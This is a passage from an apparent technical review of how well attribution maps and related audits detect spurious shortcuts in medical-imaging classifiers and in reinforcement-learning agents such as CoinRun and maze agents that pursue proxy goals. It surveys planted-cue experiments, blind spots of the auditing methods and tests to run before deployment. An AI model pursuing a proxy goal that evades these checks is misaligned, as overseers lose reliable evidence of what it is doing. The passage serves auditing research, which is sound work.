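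The obvious explanations didn't account for it. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Removing the brightest pixels, to hide differences in bone density, left the AUC at about 0.95. Gichoya and colleagues call the attribution maps for seven datasets non-contributory, because no region consistently informed the predictions.

When the researchers covered the regions that the maps highlighted, performance at predicting race fell, but the AUC was still at least 0.67. The maps had therefore found areas that mattered somewhat, though performance may have fallen partly because the altered images looked unusual. Covering these regions didn't do more because information about race was spread across the image. When the images were split into nine squares, removing any one square made little difference, and in most cases a single square was enough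 to predict race almost as well as the whole image.

An occlusion map that covers one square at a time would therefore be almost blank, as it was for V = max(c, w).

Gradient-based maps have a different problem with a cue that covers the whole image. Suppose a network gives a 224 by 224 pixel image a score of 1, with 0.05 coming from a 100-pixel metal token and 0.95 spread evenly over the other 50,076 pixels, for instance because one hospital's images are slightly brighter. Each token pixel gets 0.05/100 = 0.0005, while every other pixel gets 0.95/50,076, or about 0.000019. The token is 26 times as bright on the map, although it accounts for a twentieth of the score, so an auditor would conclude that the network relies on the token. Without the token, the map would be uniform, and software that scales each map to its own range might display only noise.

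A cue can also be in the texture of an image. Gichoya and colleagues filtered X-rays down to fine detail until radiologists could no longer tell that they were X-rays, but networks still predicted the patients' race well. Other networks predicted race well from heavily blurred images, and better than chance even at a resolution of 4 by 4 pixels. A heatmap couldn't have shown whether the networks used coarse or fine detail.

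Gichoya and colleagues trained these networks to predict race, so their experiments show that the information is available, but not whether a given diagnostic network uses it. The explanation also differs between kinds of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) studied ultrasound videos of the heart and found that race predictions were less accurate and didn't carry over well to other institutions. The networks seemed to predict race through known confounders that differ between the groups. Listing and testing those confounders gave a better answer than looking for a place in the image.

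In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided refried beans or beer, and got AUCs of 0.63 and 0.73. They chose these targets because no part of a knee can plausibly show what someone eats or drinks. They traced the predictions to several confounding variables and found that they couldn't simply remove the relevant features by processing the images. A heatmap for such a network might highlight the joint, and if the label had been a disease instead of a diet, a viewer could easily have concluded that the joint shows signs of the disease.

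### When a sound model gets a poor map

Auditors of medical models often check whether attribution maps highlight places where a radiologist wouldn't look. Such highlighting works as a warning only if maps of sound models usually highlight the disease. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) tested this by comparing maps from seven attribution methods with radiologists' outlines of signs of disease on chest X-rays. A separate group of radiologists provided a human benchmark.

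Grad-CAM generally came closest to the outlines, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the human benchmark. Grad-CAM did better when the model was more confident, and fell furthest behind on signs that were small or had complicated shapes. Its coarse grid is one likely reason. One common network has a final grid of 7 by 7 cells, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels of a 224-pixel image. On an X-ray 35 centimeters wide, each cell is 5 centimeters across, so a map that correctly highlights a 1-centimeter nodule will also highlight a lot of healthy lung, and perhaps a rib or a wire.

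If an attribution map highlights areas outside the radiologist's outline, the model may rely on a shortcut, the map may be inaccurate, or the model may use a real sign of disease that the radiologist didn't outline. Comparing the map with the outline doesn't show which explanation is correct. The comparison could also make a model look sound when it relies on a shortcut, such as detecting chest tubes.

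Even when a map highlights a specific spot, experts may disagree about what is there. Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues (2022), in *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, showed 36 radiologists a lung cancer model's maps of 20 CT scans and asked them to describe the highlighted areas. The radiologists marked 41 areas and agreed on the main label, such as "vessel" or "nodule," for only five.

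On three of the scans, the model had mistaken a benign finding for cancer. Most of the radiologists described the highlighted areas in these scans as nodules, and they used some terms associated with cancer more often than they did for the benign scans the model got right. The maps directed them to whatever had misled the model, but that didn't reliably help them see that the model was wrong. An auditor looking for a shortcut has a similar task, since the highlighted area has to look suspicious to them. Letters in the corner of an X-ray look suspicious, but a slightly unusual patch of lung probably won't.

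### The shortcuts that maps missed

These audits date from 2018 to 2024, and nearly all concern convolutional networks. They show that maps can reveal a real shortcut in a model trained on clinical data, especially when the shortcut is a compact object outside the anatomy, but not how often maps succeed.

Published cases don't show how often maps miss shortcuts, partly because researchers tend to write up the shortcuts they find. Suppose 100 models each rely on a shortcut and maps reveal 30 of them. If auditors publish those 30 and never learn of the other 70, the literature will include only shortcuts that maps revealed. Researchers discovered the known failures of maps because they had another way of finding the cue, such as covering parts of the image, matching patients or noticing inverted colors.

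Auditors also tend to choose models they already have reason to distrust. DeGrave and colleagues chose a way of assembling data that almost guaranteed a shortcut, so a highlighted marker was likely to indicate a real one. The same highlight would be weaker evidence in a model trained on well-mixed data. None of the audits included maps of comparable models known to be sound, which are needed to count false positives.

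Such a count is rarely possible with clinical data, because nobody knows everything a real model relies on. Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting a shortcut, such as hospital tags added to some training images.

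## Can an auditor find a spurious cue without knowing what to look for?

Researchers measure how well attribution maps reveal a cue that an auditor doesn't suspect by planting one in the training images of some models, leaving it out for others, and checking which models rely on it. Because they know which models are defective, they can measure how often the maps miss a defect and how often the maps make a sound model look suspicious.

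### Making sure that the model uses the cue

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted cues in three classification tasks: identifying which of five developmental stages a child had reached from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and naming a dog's breed. The cue was a small tag with a hospital's initials, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background, and it appeared in only one class. For example, the tag on the hand X-rays marked the pre-puberty class.

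A model may ignore a planted cue, so the researchers measured reliance directly. They took images that lacked the cue and that the model had not assigned to the cued class, added the cue, and counted how often the model switched to that class:

spurious score = P(cued class after adding the cue | another class before)

If a model assigns 200 hand X-rays to stages other than pre-puberty, but moves 180 of them to that class when the tag is added, its score is 0.9. Models scoring above 0.85 counted as defective, and models scoring below 0.1 for every cue and every class counted as sound. Models in between belonged to neither group, so the test only checked whether the maps could distinguish heavy reliance on a cue from almost none.

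The spurious score is an intervention test and needs no map, but only someone who knows the cue can compute it.

### How the maps scored

Adebayo and colleagues made maps with the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. They compared the maps using SSIM, the similarity index from the randomization tests, and treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

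| Measure | Maps compared | Meaning of a high score | Plain gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | Defective model's map of a tagged image, and an ideal map that marks only the tag | The map marks the tag | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Unknown cue | Defective and sound models' maps of an untagged image | The defective model's map gives no warning | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | Defective and sound models' maps of a tagged image | The sound model looks defective | 0.51 | 0.68 |

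Guided backpropagation marked the tag best but did worst on the other two measures. An auditor who chose it because it showed the tag clearly would get little warning from untagged images and could easily mistake a sound model for a defective one. This fits the earlier finding that its maps often change little when a network's weights change.

Sound models' maps should not mark the tag, yet their gradient maps had a similarity of 0.56 to the ideal map of the tag, not far below the defective models' 0.65. On the dog photographs, the sound models' gradient maps were closer to the ideal map (0.76) than the defective models' were (0.71). The sharp edges of letters may get high scores in any network. SSIM also increases when blank areas match, so a mostly dark map may resemble an ideal map that is blank except for the tag. In either case, the known-cue score by itself exaggerates how well the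 maps reveal reliance on the tag.

The blurred background was much harder to detect. On the hand X-rays, the known-cue scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.21. No method scored above 0.35 on any of the three tasks, so even an auditor who suspected the blur would have learned little from these maps.

SSIM only roughly approximates what a person would notice, and it can fail badly. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) used it to score heatmaps of pure noise. The noise scored 0.965 on the known-cue measure, as if it marked the cue almost perfectly, and 0.996 on both of the other measures. But Adebayo and colleagues report a similarity below 0.00023 for two random images, so the result must depend on how researchers set up the comparison.

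One possible reason is the constant C₂ in the SSIM formula, which software commonly sets to 0.0009 for pixel values between 0 and 1. If two unrelated maps each have a variance of 0.0001, the factor given earlier comes to 0.0009/0.0011, or about 0.82. Faint maps can therefore get high SSIM scores even when they are unrelated. Adebayo and colleagues describe their maps of the hand X-rays as quite faint, so some of the scores in the table may be too high.

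### A difference that the auditor cannot see

The gradient's unknown-cue score of 0.37 means that the defective and sound models' maps differed on untagged images. But an auditor usually has only the model under examination. Without a sound model for comparison, the auditor cannot tell that a map emphasizing slightly different parts of the hand is unusual. Even with one, the auditor would need to know how much sound models' maps differ from one another, because retraining with a new random seed also changes maps.

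Cardozo and colleagues dealt with this by training 100 defective and 100 sound models for each of three cues, all on pictures of simple shapes. They then trained a second classifier on maps from 70 models of each kind to tell which kind of model a map came from, and tested it on maps from the other 30 of each.

| Planted cue | Accuracy on the cued class, cue absent | Accuracy on other classes, cue absent |
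|---|---|---|
| Small square in a corner | 84% | 59% |
| Vertical stripe | 90% | 69% |
| Noise over the whole image | 86% | 61% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so the maps of clean images contain information about the fault. A defective model may, for example, still respond to the place where the cue usually appears. But the second classifier was trained on 140 models that the researchers had already labeled sound or defective, and it was tested on the same cue. An auditor who doesn't know the cue can't assemble that training set. Cardozo and colleagues add that people often can't see the differences the classifier detects.

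An auditor might also find the cue by chance. The unknown-cue measure covers only images that lack the cue, but an auditor can look at training images, many of which contain it. If a fifth of them carried the tag, a random sample of 20 would have about a 99% chance of including at least one tagged image. Whether the auditor would then treat a highlighted tag as a warning depends on how people read attribution maps.

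### People judging the models

To find out, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned a randomly chosen group that the model might rely on spurious cues and told the rest nothing. Some participants saw only the model's predictions, while others also saw one of three kinds of explanation. These were the median ratings:

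| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Defective model, no warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who had not been warned, SmoothGrad maps lowered the defective model's median rating from 4 to 3, a statistically significant drop. The maps made people less confident in the model, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and a safety check has to lead people to reject a defective model. Among people who saw maps, the warning did not lower the rating further.

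Only the warned participants who saw concept scores rejected the defective model. The scores came from TCAV, a method that tests whether a model is sensitive to a concept the user names. The user collects images that show the concept, such as a hospital tag, and images that don't. A simple classifier finds the direction in the network's activations that separates the two sets, and TCAV measures how much a class score changes along that direction. A score for a named concept may be easier to act on than a heatmap, but the user has to think of the concept first. When Adebayo and colleagues tested only legitimate concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints in a hand X-ray, the scores did not distinguish a defective model from a sound one.

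One-point differences between these medians are not very reliable. Among warned participants who saw no explanation, the defective model got a higher median than the sound one.

Also, only 51 of the 200 participants were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 99 had little or no familiarity with the field. A professional auditor might have done better, especially one who could ask for more images or remove a highlighted object and rerun the model. This objection is weaker for the warned group, since seeing that a tag is not part of a dog takes no technical training.

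An earlier experiment gave more favorable results. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. Here the planted cue was the whole background. The participants' median ratings on the same five-point scale were:

| Type of map | Sound model | Defective model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 4 | 2 |
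| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 |

With each type of map, most participants said the defective model's map did not highlight the part of the image they expected. This is some of the best evidence that people can notice a cue without knowing it in advance. A map that highlights the scenery around a dog is easier to recognize as odd than one that highlights the dog and a small tag. Some participants still recommended the defective model. No group saw the predictions without maps, so the study does not show how much the maps contributed.

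### When researchers know where the cue is

In a 2020 experiment, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on images in which every bird appeared against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network could tell sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy when the animals were missing. The team concluded that all 15 attribution methods they tried could identify the background as the cue.

The scores behind this conclusion depend on what counts as a correct map. One standard is that the map should give the whole background full weight and the animal none. A more lenient standard is that it should resemble the map the same method produces for the background alone. VarGrad, which is like SmoothGrad but uses the variance of the noisy maps instead of their average, scored 0.075 by the first standard and 0.98 by the second.

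Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) raised a more basic objection in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* They found that a network trained on these images could be highly accurate using the animals alone, the backgrounds alone, or both, so a map that highlights the dog could be correct.

Their own experiment forced the network to use the planted cue. They took photographs of two bird species and randomly gave each image one of two labels, so the species no longer predicted the label. They then added a cue, such as a watermark, only to images with one of the labels. A network that labels more than 95% of new images correctly must be using the presence or absence of the cue.

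Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks this way, using five kinds of cue: a watermark, blurring, extra noise, and changes in brightness or hue. For the 70% of networks that passed 95% accuracy, they measured the share of each map's total score that fell inside the region where the cue could appear. This share should have been close to 100%, but none of the five attribution methods achieved that consistently.

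SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by hiding combinations of regions and measuring the effect on the output, performed best. When the cue region covered 40% of the image, SHAP placed an average of 69% of the total score there, compared with the 40% expected from a random map. Its success depended strongly on the type of cue, and it did better on more visible watermarks. No method reliably detected inconspicuous cues, which are the ones an auditor needs the most help finding.

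The maps were also often worse at showing that a network relied on the absence of a watermark. Suppose a network classifies any photograph without a watermark as a tern. A correct map of a tern photograph has to highlight the empty place where a watermark would have been, and an auditor could easily dismiss that highlight as noise.

Attention weights did no better in a similar test on text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews with one label and to "a" in the others. The network classified over 97% of the reviews correctly, so it must have used the articles. But articles received only 8.6% of the attention, close to their 7.9% share of the words. As in a vision transformer, a word with a high weight may have carried information from its neighbors, including the articles.

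Results on chest X-rays were better for some methods. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, trained networks to detect an enlarged heart and planted a cue in the images: a hospital tag, bright vertical lines, or a slanting dark area at the bottom. They measured the share of the cue's pixels that fell in the top-scoring 10% of each map. For a random map, that share would be about 10%. To ensure the cue mattered, they used only images where adding or removing it flipped the network's diagnosis.

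SHAP did extremely well on the tag but poorly on the vertical lines. It scores whole segments of the image, and a small tag is more likely than the lines to fit inside one segment. Guided backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the model relied on the cue, which is consistent with its high false-alarm score on the hand X-rays.

Sun and colleagues conclude that SHAP and a network called Attri-Net can reliably identify faulty behavior. Their evidence supports this for an auditor who already knows where the cue is. They did not examine whether a person would notice the cue, which they call the ultimate test of such methods. The 2022 study of hands, knees and dogs did not include SHAP, so its poor results for gradient-based maps may not apply to every method.

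Attri-Net comes closer to revealing an unknown cue. It draws a map for each disease and bases its diagnosis on those maps, so the explanation is part of the model. It also produces a summary map of the evidence it treats as typical for each disease. In *Attri-Net* (2024), researchers planted the text "CXR-ROOM1" on X-rays showing an enlarged heart, and the text was clearly legible in the summary map for that condition. It was also faintly visible in the map for edema, a buildup of fluid, although they had not planted it for that diagnosis.

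An auditor who had never heard of the tag could have read it there. But a developer would have to train this kind of network from the start, and a summary map probably works best for a cue that looks the same and appears in the same place in every image.

### A cue that is missing from the test image

Even a perfect attribution map cannot highlight an object that isn't in the test image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) demonstrates this with a network that tells sheep from cows. The researchers put a red square in the corner of the training images of sheep but left the test images unchanged. The network learned to rely on the square and often misclassified sheep without it as cows. For one of these mistakes, Grad-CAM highlighted mainly the sheep, so an auditor could have concluded that the network was using the right part of the image and had confused two similar animals.

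The researchers found the square by making maps of training images instead. Their method calculates how each training image would change the network's weights and finds the images whose effect is most closely related to that of the misclassified test image. It then measures how sensitive this relationship is to each pixel of the training image. The most influential images showed sheep with the red square, and the maps highlighted the square.

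In a second experiment, they varied the share of dog training images with a patch from 0% to 100%. As the share grew, more of the highest-scoring pixels in influential training images fell inside the patch. But they also put the patch on test images of ships, which an auditor could do only after suspecting the patch. The sheep example didn't require suspecting the cue in advance, but it did require a visible mistake. If the test images had also carried the square, the network would have seemed accurate, leaving no error to trace. An ordinary map of a test image might then have revealed the square.

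Searching an agent's training data this way would take much more work, since the published CoinRun agent trained for about two billion steps.

### Partial reliance on a cue

Real models may combine a spurious cue with legitimate evidence, and a useful method should show how much each contributes. Zhou and colleagues tested this by letting some labels keep their original value. If 80% of the labels do, a network that uses only the birds can be right at most 80% of the time. For a network that is always right, Shapley values assign the cue at least 70% of the accuracy above chance. As the birds became more informative, SHAP gave less weight to a watermark, as it should, but not to the other cues.

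*Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) instead varied how often the cue appeared. It added a colored block, with a different color for each class, to 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the training images, and trained a separate classifier at each rate. It measured reliance on the block by comparing each classifier's accuracy on clean images with its accuracy on a set of images where the block appeared at the same rate as in training.

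They then measured how much the classifiers relied on legitimate features, such as eyeglasses in photographs of faces. Their method uses a model trained on images and text to find pictures that show a named feature, locates the feature, hides it and records the change in the classifier's output. The measured influence of legitimate features should have fallen as reliance on the block grew, and with this method it did so fairly consistently, with correlations of 0.85 for faces and 0.82 for everyday scenes. TCAV's correlations were 0.27 and −0.42, neither statistically significant. TCAV had helped the warned participants in 2022 because they could use it to test for the planted cue by name, but here the researchers tested only other features.

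This suggests a way to look for a cue without naming it. If hiding every feature that ought to matter barely changes a model's output, the model probably relies on something else. But Tokas and colleagues could compare 11 classifiers on each dataset, and an auditor with only one would not know how small an effect should cause concern. The method also works only for features with a location, so it couldn't hide the lighting of a photograph.

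Most of these experiments used small or old networks. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues used a small convolutional network and ResNet-50, a design from 2015. The scores from these networks may not carry over to large vision transformers. But with a larger network, an auditor would still have no sound model for comparison and could still be using test images that lack the cue. The networks tested are also reasonably similar to the convolutional networks in the CoinRun and maze agents.

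## Which checks should accompany attribution maps before deployment?

A team about to deploy a visual agent usually has the agent, its training levels and a simulator, but no second agent it knows is sound. The team's most important check is to watch the agent in scenes where the intended goal and a proxy goal require different actions. Attribution maps can help the team choose those scenes. Other methods can find proxies the team did not suspect, or test a suspected proxy by changing the network.

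### Comparing maps across a whole dataset

An auditor who looks at maps one at a time can miss a pattern that shows up only across many images. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues automated part of the search with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which shrinks the maps of a whole dataset and groups the ones that look alike. The auditor can then inspect a few typical maps instead of thousands. If a classifier relied on a watermark in some of its images, the maps of those images might form their own group, and the auditor could find it without first suspecting the watermark.

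Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* that SpRAy's groups don't single out shortcuts by themselves, so a person has to inspect them to find one. That would be a problem with the mouse, because its maps would probably group by where it was standing. A group of maps with a bright corner would also fit a mouse that had learned to seek the cheese, since the cheese is in the corner of every training maze.

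OSCAR, from Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, replaces the inspection with a statistical test, but somebody has to name the suspected cue. For example, an auditor might suspect that a network diagnoses a lung condition partly from signs of the patient's sex. The method has five steps:

1. Train two more networks on data in which sex doesn't predict the condition. One, the reference network, predicts the condition, and the other predicts sex.
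2. Make an attribution map of every test image for all three networks.
3. Divide each map into regions, average the scores in each region, and rank the regions.
4. Take each region's median rank over all the images, which gives one ranking per network.
5. Measure how closely the audited network's ranking matches the sex network's, after removing whatever the reference network's ranking can explain.

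The last step is a partial correlation. If T is the audited network, A the network that predicts sex, B the reference network, and r the correlation between two rankings, it equals

(r_TA − r_TB × r_AB) / √((1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_AB²))

If r_TB and r_AB are both 0.5 and r_TA is 0.8, the partial correlation is 0.73, so the audited network shares something with the sex network that the reference network lacks. If r_TA is instead 0.25, it is 0.

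Achara and colleagues shuffle the regions 10,000 times to see how often a correlation this strong arises by chance. This test is probably too lenient. On one of their networks, the Grad-CAM map has only 49 cells, and they enlarge it and divide it into more than 49 regions. Neighboring regions therefore have similar ranks. Shuffling destroys this similarity, so strong correlations seem to arise by chance less often than they do.

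The method did respond to the strength of the shortcut. The researchers trained networks to recognize blond hair in photographs of faces and fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, using 10,000 images, only 50 of which broke the link between the label and the person's sex. The partial correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97. As the share of images that broke the link rose to 40%, the correlations fell to around zero for the X-rays and below zero for the faces.

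Comparing what the networks encoded was much less informative. A simple classifier could predict a person's sex from the features of a biased face network with an AUC of 0.982 and from those of a balanced one with an AUC of 0.972, even though the biased network relied on that information far more.

Achara and colleagues also tested the highlighted regions by turning down the network's features in regions linked to sex and turning up those in regions linked to hair. For one face network, the lowest accuracy for any combination of sex and hair color rose from 20.8% to 74.8%, compared with an average of 21.1% when the regions were shuffled. On chest X-rays, the same procedure raised one network's lowest group accuracy from 25.9% to 30.3% and slightly lowered another's. The regions on faces evidently affected the network's predictions, but the X-ray shortcut was probably too spread out for this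 procedure to work well.

An agent's auditor may not be able to supply the aligned images and reference network that OSCAR needs. CoinRun scrolls, so the same region of the frame may show a wall at one moment and a pit at the next. The reference network is a bigger obstacle, because a reference mouse would have to train on mazes with the cheese away from the corner, and a developer who has such mazes can run the original mouse in them.

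#### Several shortcuts in one model

OSCAR produces one ranking for the whole dataset, so averaging can hide a shortcut that the model uses in only some images. The 2026 method keeps each image's rankings separate. It computes one map of the regions that support the match with the attribute network and another for the reference network. It then sorts images with similar pairs of maps into groups, usually eight, and shows typical images from each group along with the group's error rate.

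In the 2026 experiments, Achara and colleagues used the groups to look for model errors on images of faces, birds, chest X-rays, tissue samples and skin lesions. They estimated each group's error rate on half of the test images and ranked the other half by risk. The riskiest fifth contained clearly more than a fifth of the errors. In one group of faces, the model misclassified nine of the ten most typical images, most of which showed blond men. This method helps an auditor decide which images to inspect, but it requires known errors, and an agent that pursues a proxy goal may make none on its training levels.

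The maps were less successful at locating the shortcuts. If the marked regions carried the shortcut, hiding them should have narrowed the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy across groups of images. It did so in only 5 of 20 comparisons. Weakening the shortcut regions inside the network while strengthening the legitimate ones narrowed the gap for all ten combinations of dataset and network, by 0.1 to 12.8 percentage points. However, part of that gain may come from strengthening the legitimate regions.

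A region can be bright on these maps even if the model doesn't rely on it. Each region's score is the product of two numbers, one for each of the two networks. Each number measures how much higher or lower that network ranks the region than the third network would predict. The score is 4 whether both numbers are 2 or both are −2, so a region that both networks neglect can be as bright as one that both favor.

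### Building scenes in which goals disagree

A team can start its list of candidate proxies with everything that regularly accompanied reward in training. This includes places, landmarks, directions, intermediate steps, elapsed time, and single properties of the goal object, such as its color. The team should then add anything the attribution maps highlight that an agent pursuing the intended goal would not need.

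Each candidate needs a scene in which following it means missing the intended goal. For a CoinRun agent, the list might begin like this:

| Possible goal | Scene | What an agent with this goal would do |
|---|---|---|
| Move right | The agent starts in the middle with the coin to its left | Run away from the coin |
| Reach a tall wall | A tall wall to the left and the coin to the right | Go left |
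| Reach a coin beside a wall | A coin on open ground | Pass the coin |
| Touch anything yellow | A yellow gem closer than the coin | Go to the gem first |

No single scene covers the whole list. An agent that always moves right would collect the coin in the second scene and appear to have learned the right goal. Even when an agent fails, two candidate goals may still explain its behavior, which is why Langosco and colleagues needed a permeable wall to distinguish "move right" from "reach the wall".

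The best test levels are those in which every efficient route to the proxy misses the intended goal. A level that is distinguishing in the sense that Abdel Sadek and colleagues use can still be a weak test, because some policies that are perfect for the proxy may also reach the intended goal there by accident. For example, if the cheese lies on one of two equally short routes to the corner, a corner-seeking mouse may run into it, just as CoinRun agents often ran into the coin.

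The team should also make the changes by editing the game's state, as Atrey and colleagues did with Atari games, so that the frames look normal. If the agent fails, someone has to watch its behavior to tell whether it pursued the wrong goal or lacked the ability to reach the right one.

### What 300 levels without a mistake show

Suppose an attribution map suggests that the end wall matters to a CoinRun agent. The team moves the coin away from the wall in 300 randomly generated levels, and the agent goes to the coin every time. If the agent makes the wrong choice with probability p in levels of this kind, the chance of seeing no wrong choice in 300 levels is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

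p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If the agent makes no wrong choices in 300 levels, the team can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%. With no mistakes, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of levels, so a limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000 levels. One wrong choice in 300 levels would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

A limit of 1% may still be too high, because an agent that plays 10,000 such levels after deployment could go wrong in 100 of them. The calculation assumes that the levels are independent and similar to those the agent will meet, so 300 small variations on one layout would support a much weaker conclusion.

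Accidental successes weaken it too. Suppose the team counts a level as a success whenever the agent touches the coin, and an agent running right touches it by accident 55.5% of the time, as Armstrong and colleagues found for their simple baseline. Then only 44.5% of the levels in which the agent chases the wrong goal would count as failures, and the limit on how often it chases that goal would be 0.99%/0.445, or about 2.2%. The team can avoid this problem by using levels in which an agent running right can't reach the coin by accident.

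The result doesn't cover proxies that the team did not test. An agent that goes to anything yellow would also pass all 300 levels, and might then choose a yellow gem over the coin every time. Testing more proxies takes more levels. To be 95% confident that the failure rates for five proxies are all below 1%, a team could require 99% confidence for each, which takes about 460 levels per proxy with no failures.

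### Searching for scenes that nobody thought of

A computer can search for revealing levels without knowing the proxy. Regret-based environment design, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied as a way to train agents, looks for levels with high regret:

regret = best possible return − the agent's return

Searching for levels with a low return would turn up many that no agent could solve. If the cheese is walled off, the best possible return and the mouse's return are both 0, so the regret is 0. If the best route earns 0.9 and the mouse earns 0 because it went to the corner, the regret is 0.9.

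Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two search methods. One draws levels from the ordinary training generator, keeps those with the highest regret, and trains the agent on them repeatedly. The other also makes random edits to the levels it has kept. Under both methods, an agent that heads for the corner and ignores the cheese gets more and more mazes with the cheese away from the corner, until going to the corner no longer works.

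In theory, training to minimize worst-case regret solves the problem. If training comes within ε of the best possible worst-case regret, the agent's average return is provably at most ε below the best possible on any mix of levels in the search space. The search methods were imperfect in practice, but in the maze with cheese in the corner, all the regret-based versions succeeded when 1% of levels separated the goals, while ordinary training needed about 10%. When given the exact best return for every level, the editing method worked in all three test environments even when only 0.001% of levels separated the goals.

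Developers rarely know the best possible return on a level, so they usually estimate it as the highest return the agent has earned there. Suppose a good agent could open three chests on a level, but this agent has never opened more than one and still opens one. The true regret is two chests' worth of reward, but the estimated regret is zero, so the search discards the level. Something like this seems to have happened in the game with keys and chests, where the editing method with estimated returns did worse than ordinary training.

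A team could run the same search on a finished agent without further training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not try this, but it would address the main weakness of a candidate list, which is that people have to think of the candidates. The team would need a reward that stays correct even in strange levels and a generator that can vary levels in the right way. If the generator always puts the coin at the far right, the search will never find a level with the coin elsewhere. When no training levels separated the goals, the editing method worked only if its edits could create levels that did. Someone would also have to watch the agent in the levels the search found, because high regret can come from a lack of skill as well as from a wrong goal.

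ACE, the method that Armstrong and colleagues tested on CoinRun, uses new scenes without rewards. After ordinary training, their agent explored 50 levels with the coin moved and saved its first 50 time steps in each. The algorithm compared these frames with rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate rewards that fit the training data, one for reaching the right end of the level and one for getting the coin. A person looked at a typical picture for each reward and chose the one for the coin.

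The agent then trained for another 100,000 time steps on the chosen reward. It got the coin in 71.70% of new levels, compared with 65.42% for a version that pursued the average of the two rewards, without a human choosing between them, and 59.13% for the standard agent. The agent trained on the chosen reward still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels.

The two pictures help an audit by showing a person which goals the training data did not separate. But the new levels already had to have the coin away from the wall, even if nobody told the algorithm this. ACE is also proprietary, which limits how far outsiders can check it, and the published test covers only one game.

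### Predicting preferences from training history

If developers could predict an agent's preferences from how they trained it, they would know which scenes to worry about before running any. Brown and Young tried to make such predictions for their maze agents, which learned to reach one object, or first one object and then another. They ran each agent 100 times on each of the 276 pairs of objects.

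The object rankings were 89.73% accurate on held-back pairs, but each ranking was built from the agent's own choices in the other three quarters of the pairs, not from training history. Pairs for which the agent had no clear preference were left out. An auditor repeating this would first have to run 207 × 100 = 20,700 episodes with the agent.

The prediction from training history uses a simple model of learning called latent policy gradients. Training on an object raises its value to a fixed level, and the values of similar objects rise by a share of the same amount:

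new value of o = old value of o + (target − old value of g) × K(o, g)/K(g, g)

Here g is the object the agent trains on, o is any other object, and K measures how similarly the network treats two objects. Brown and Young fitted K, the target and the starting values to the choices of 298 agents.

In the published numbers, for example, training an agent to reach a red cross raises the value of that object from −1.38 to the target of 1.43. The value of a blue cross rises 63% as much, from −1.19 to 0.57, while the value of a red ring rises only 25% as much, from −2.03 to −1.34. After training, the blue cross's value is 1.91 higher than the red ring's, so when the agent reaches one of the two, it should be the blue cross about 87% of the time.

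The model predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of the clear cases. That figure includes agents that the researchers used to fit the model, so it probably overstates how well the method would do on a new agent. In separate tests, a model fitted only to agents with one stage of training gave useful predictions for agents with two.

A team that tries to correct a wrong goal by further training should repeat its tests afterward. Preferences from the first stage of training often persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. A mouse retrained with cheese in new places, for example, may still be drawn to the corner.

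The method is not yet a practical check for most agents. It needs a large family of similar agents with known preferences. Brown and Young used one kind of network, one training algorithm and one random seed per training history. Their candidate goals were all objects with a color and a shape, so the model cannot represent a preference for moving right.

### Editing the agent's activations

Researchers can test an interpretation of an attribution map by changing the network's internal activations and watching what the agent does. In 2023, Mini, Turner and colleagues studied a maze-solving mouse's network and found "cheese channels", sets of activations that tracked the cheese. They could partly redirect the mouse by changing these channels.

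A follow-up experiment used Heist, a game in which the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem. The researchers built a maze without locks and put each key and the gem in a different arm. The keys were useless, but the agent still went to the blue key first 93% of the time. This looks like a proxy goal, and the test that found it didn't require access to the network.

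Editing the agent's activations helped explain the habit. When the researchers added 4.8 to every activation in one layer, the agent went to the green key first 94% of the time. When they subtracted 5.8, it went to the red key 52% of the time. Activations in this layer start out strongly negative and rise as the agent collects keys, so raising them all may imitate a later stage of the game, when the blue key is already gone.

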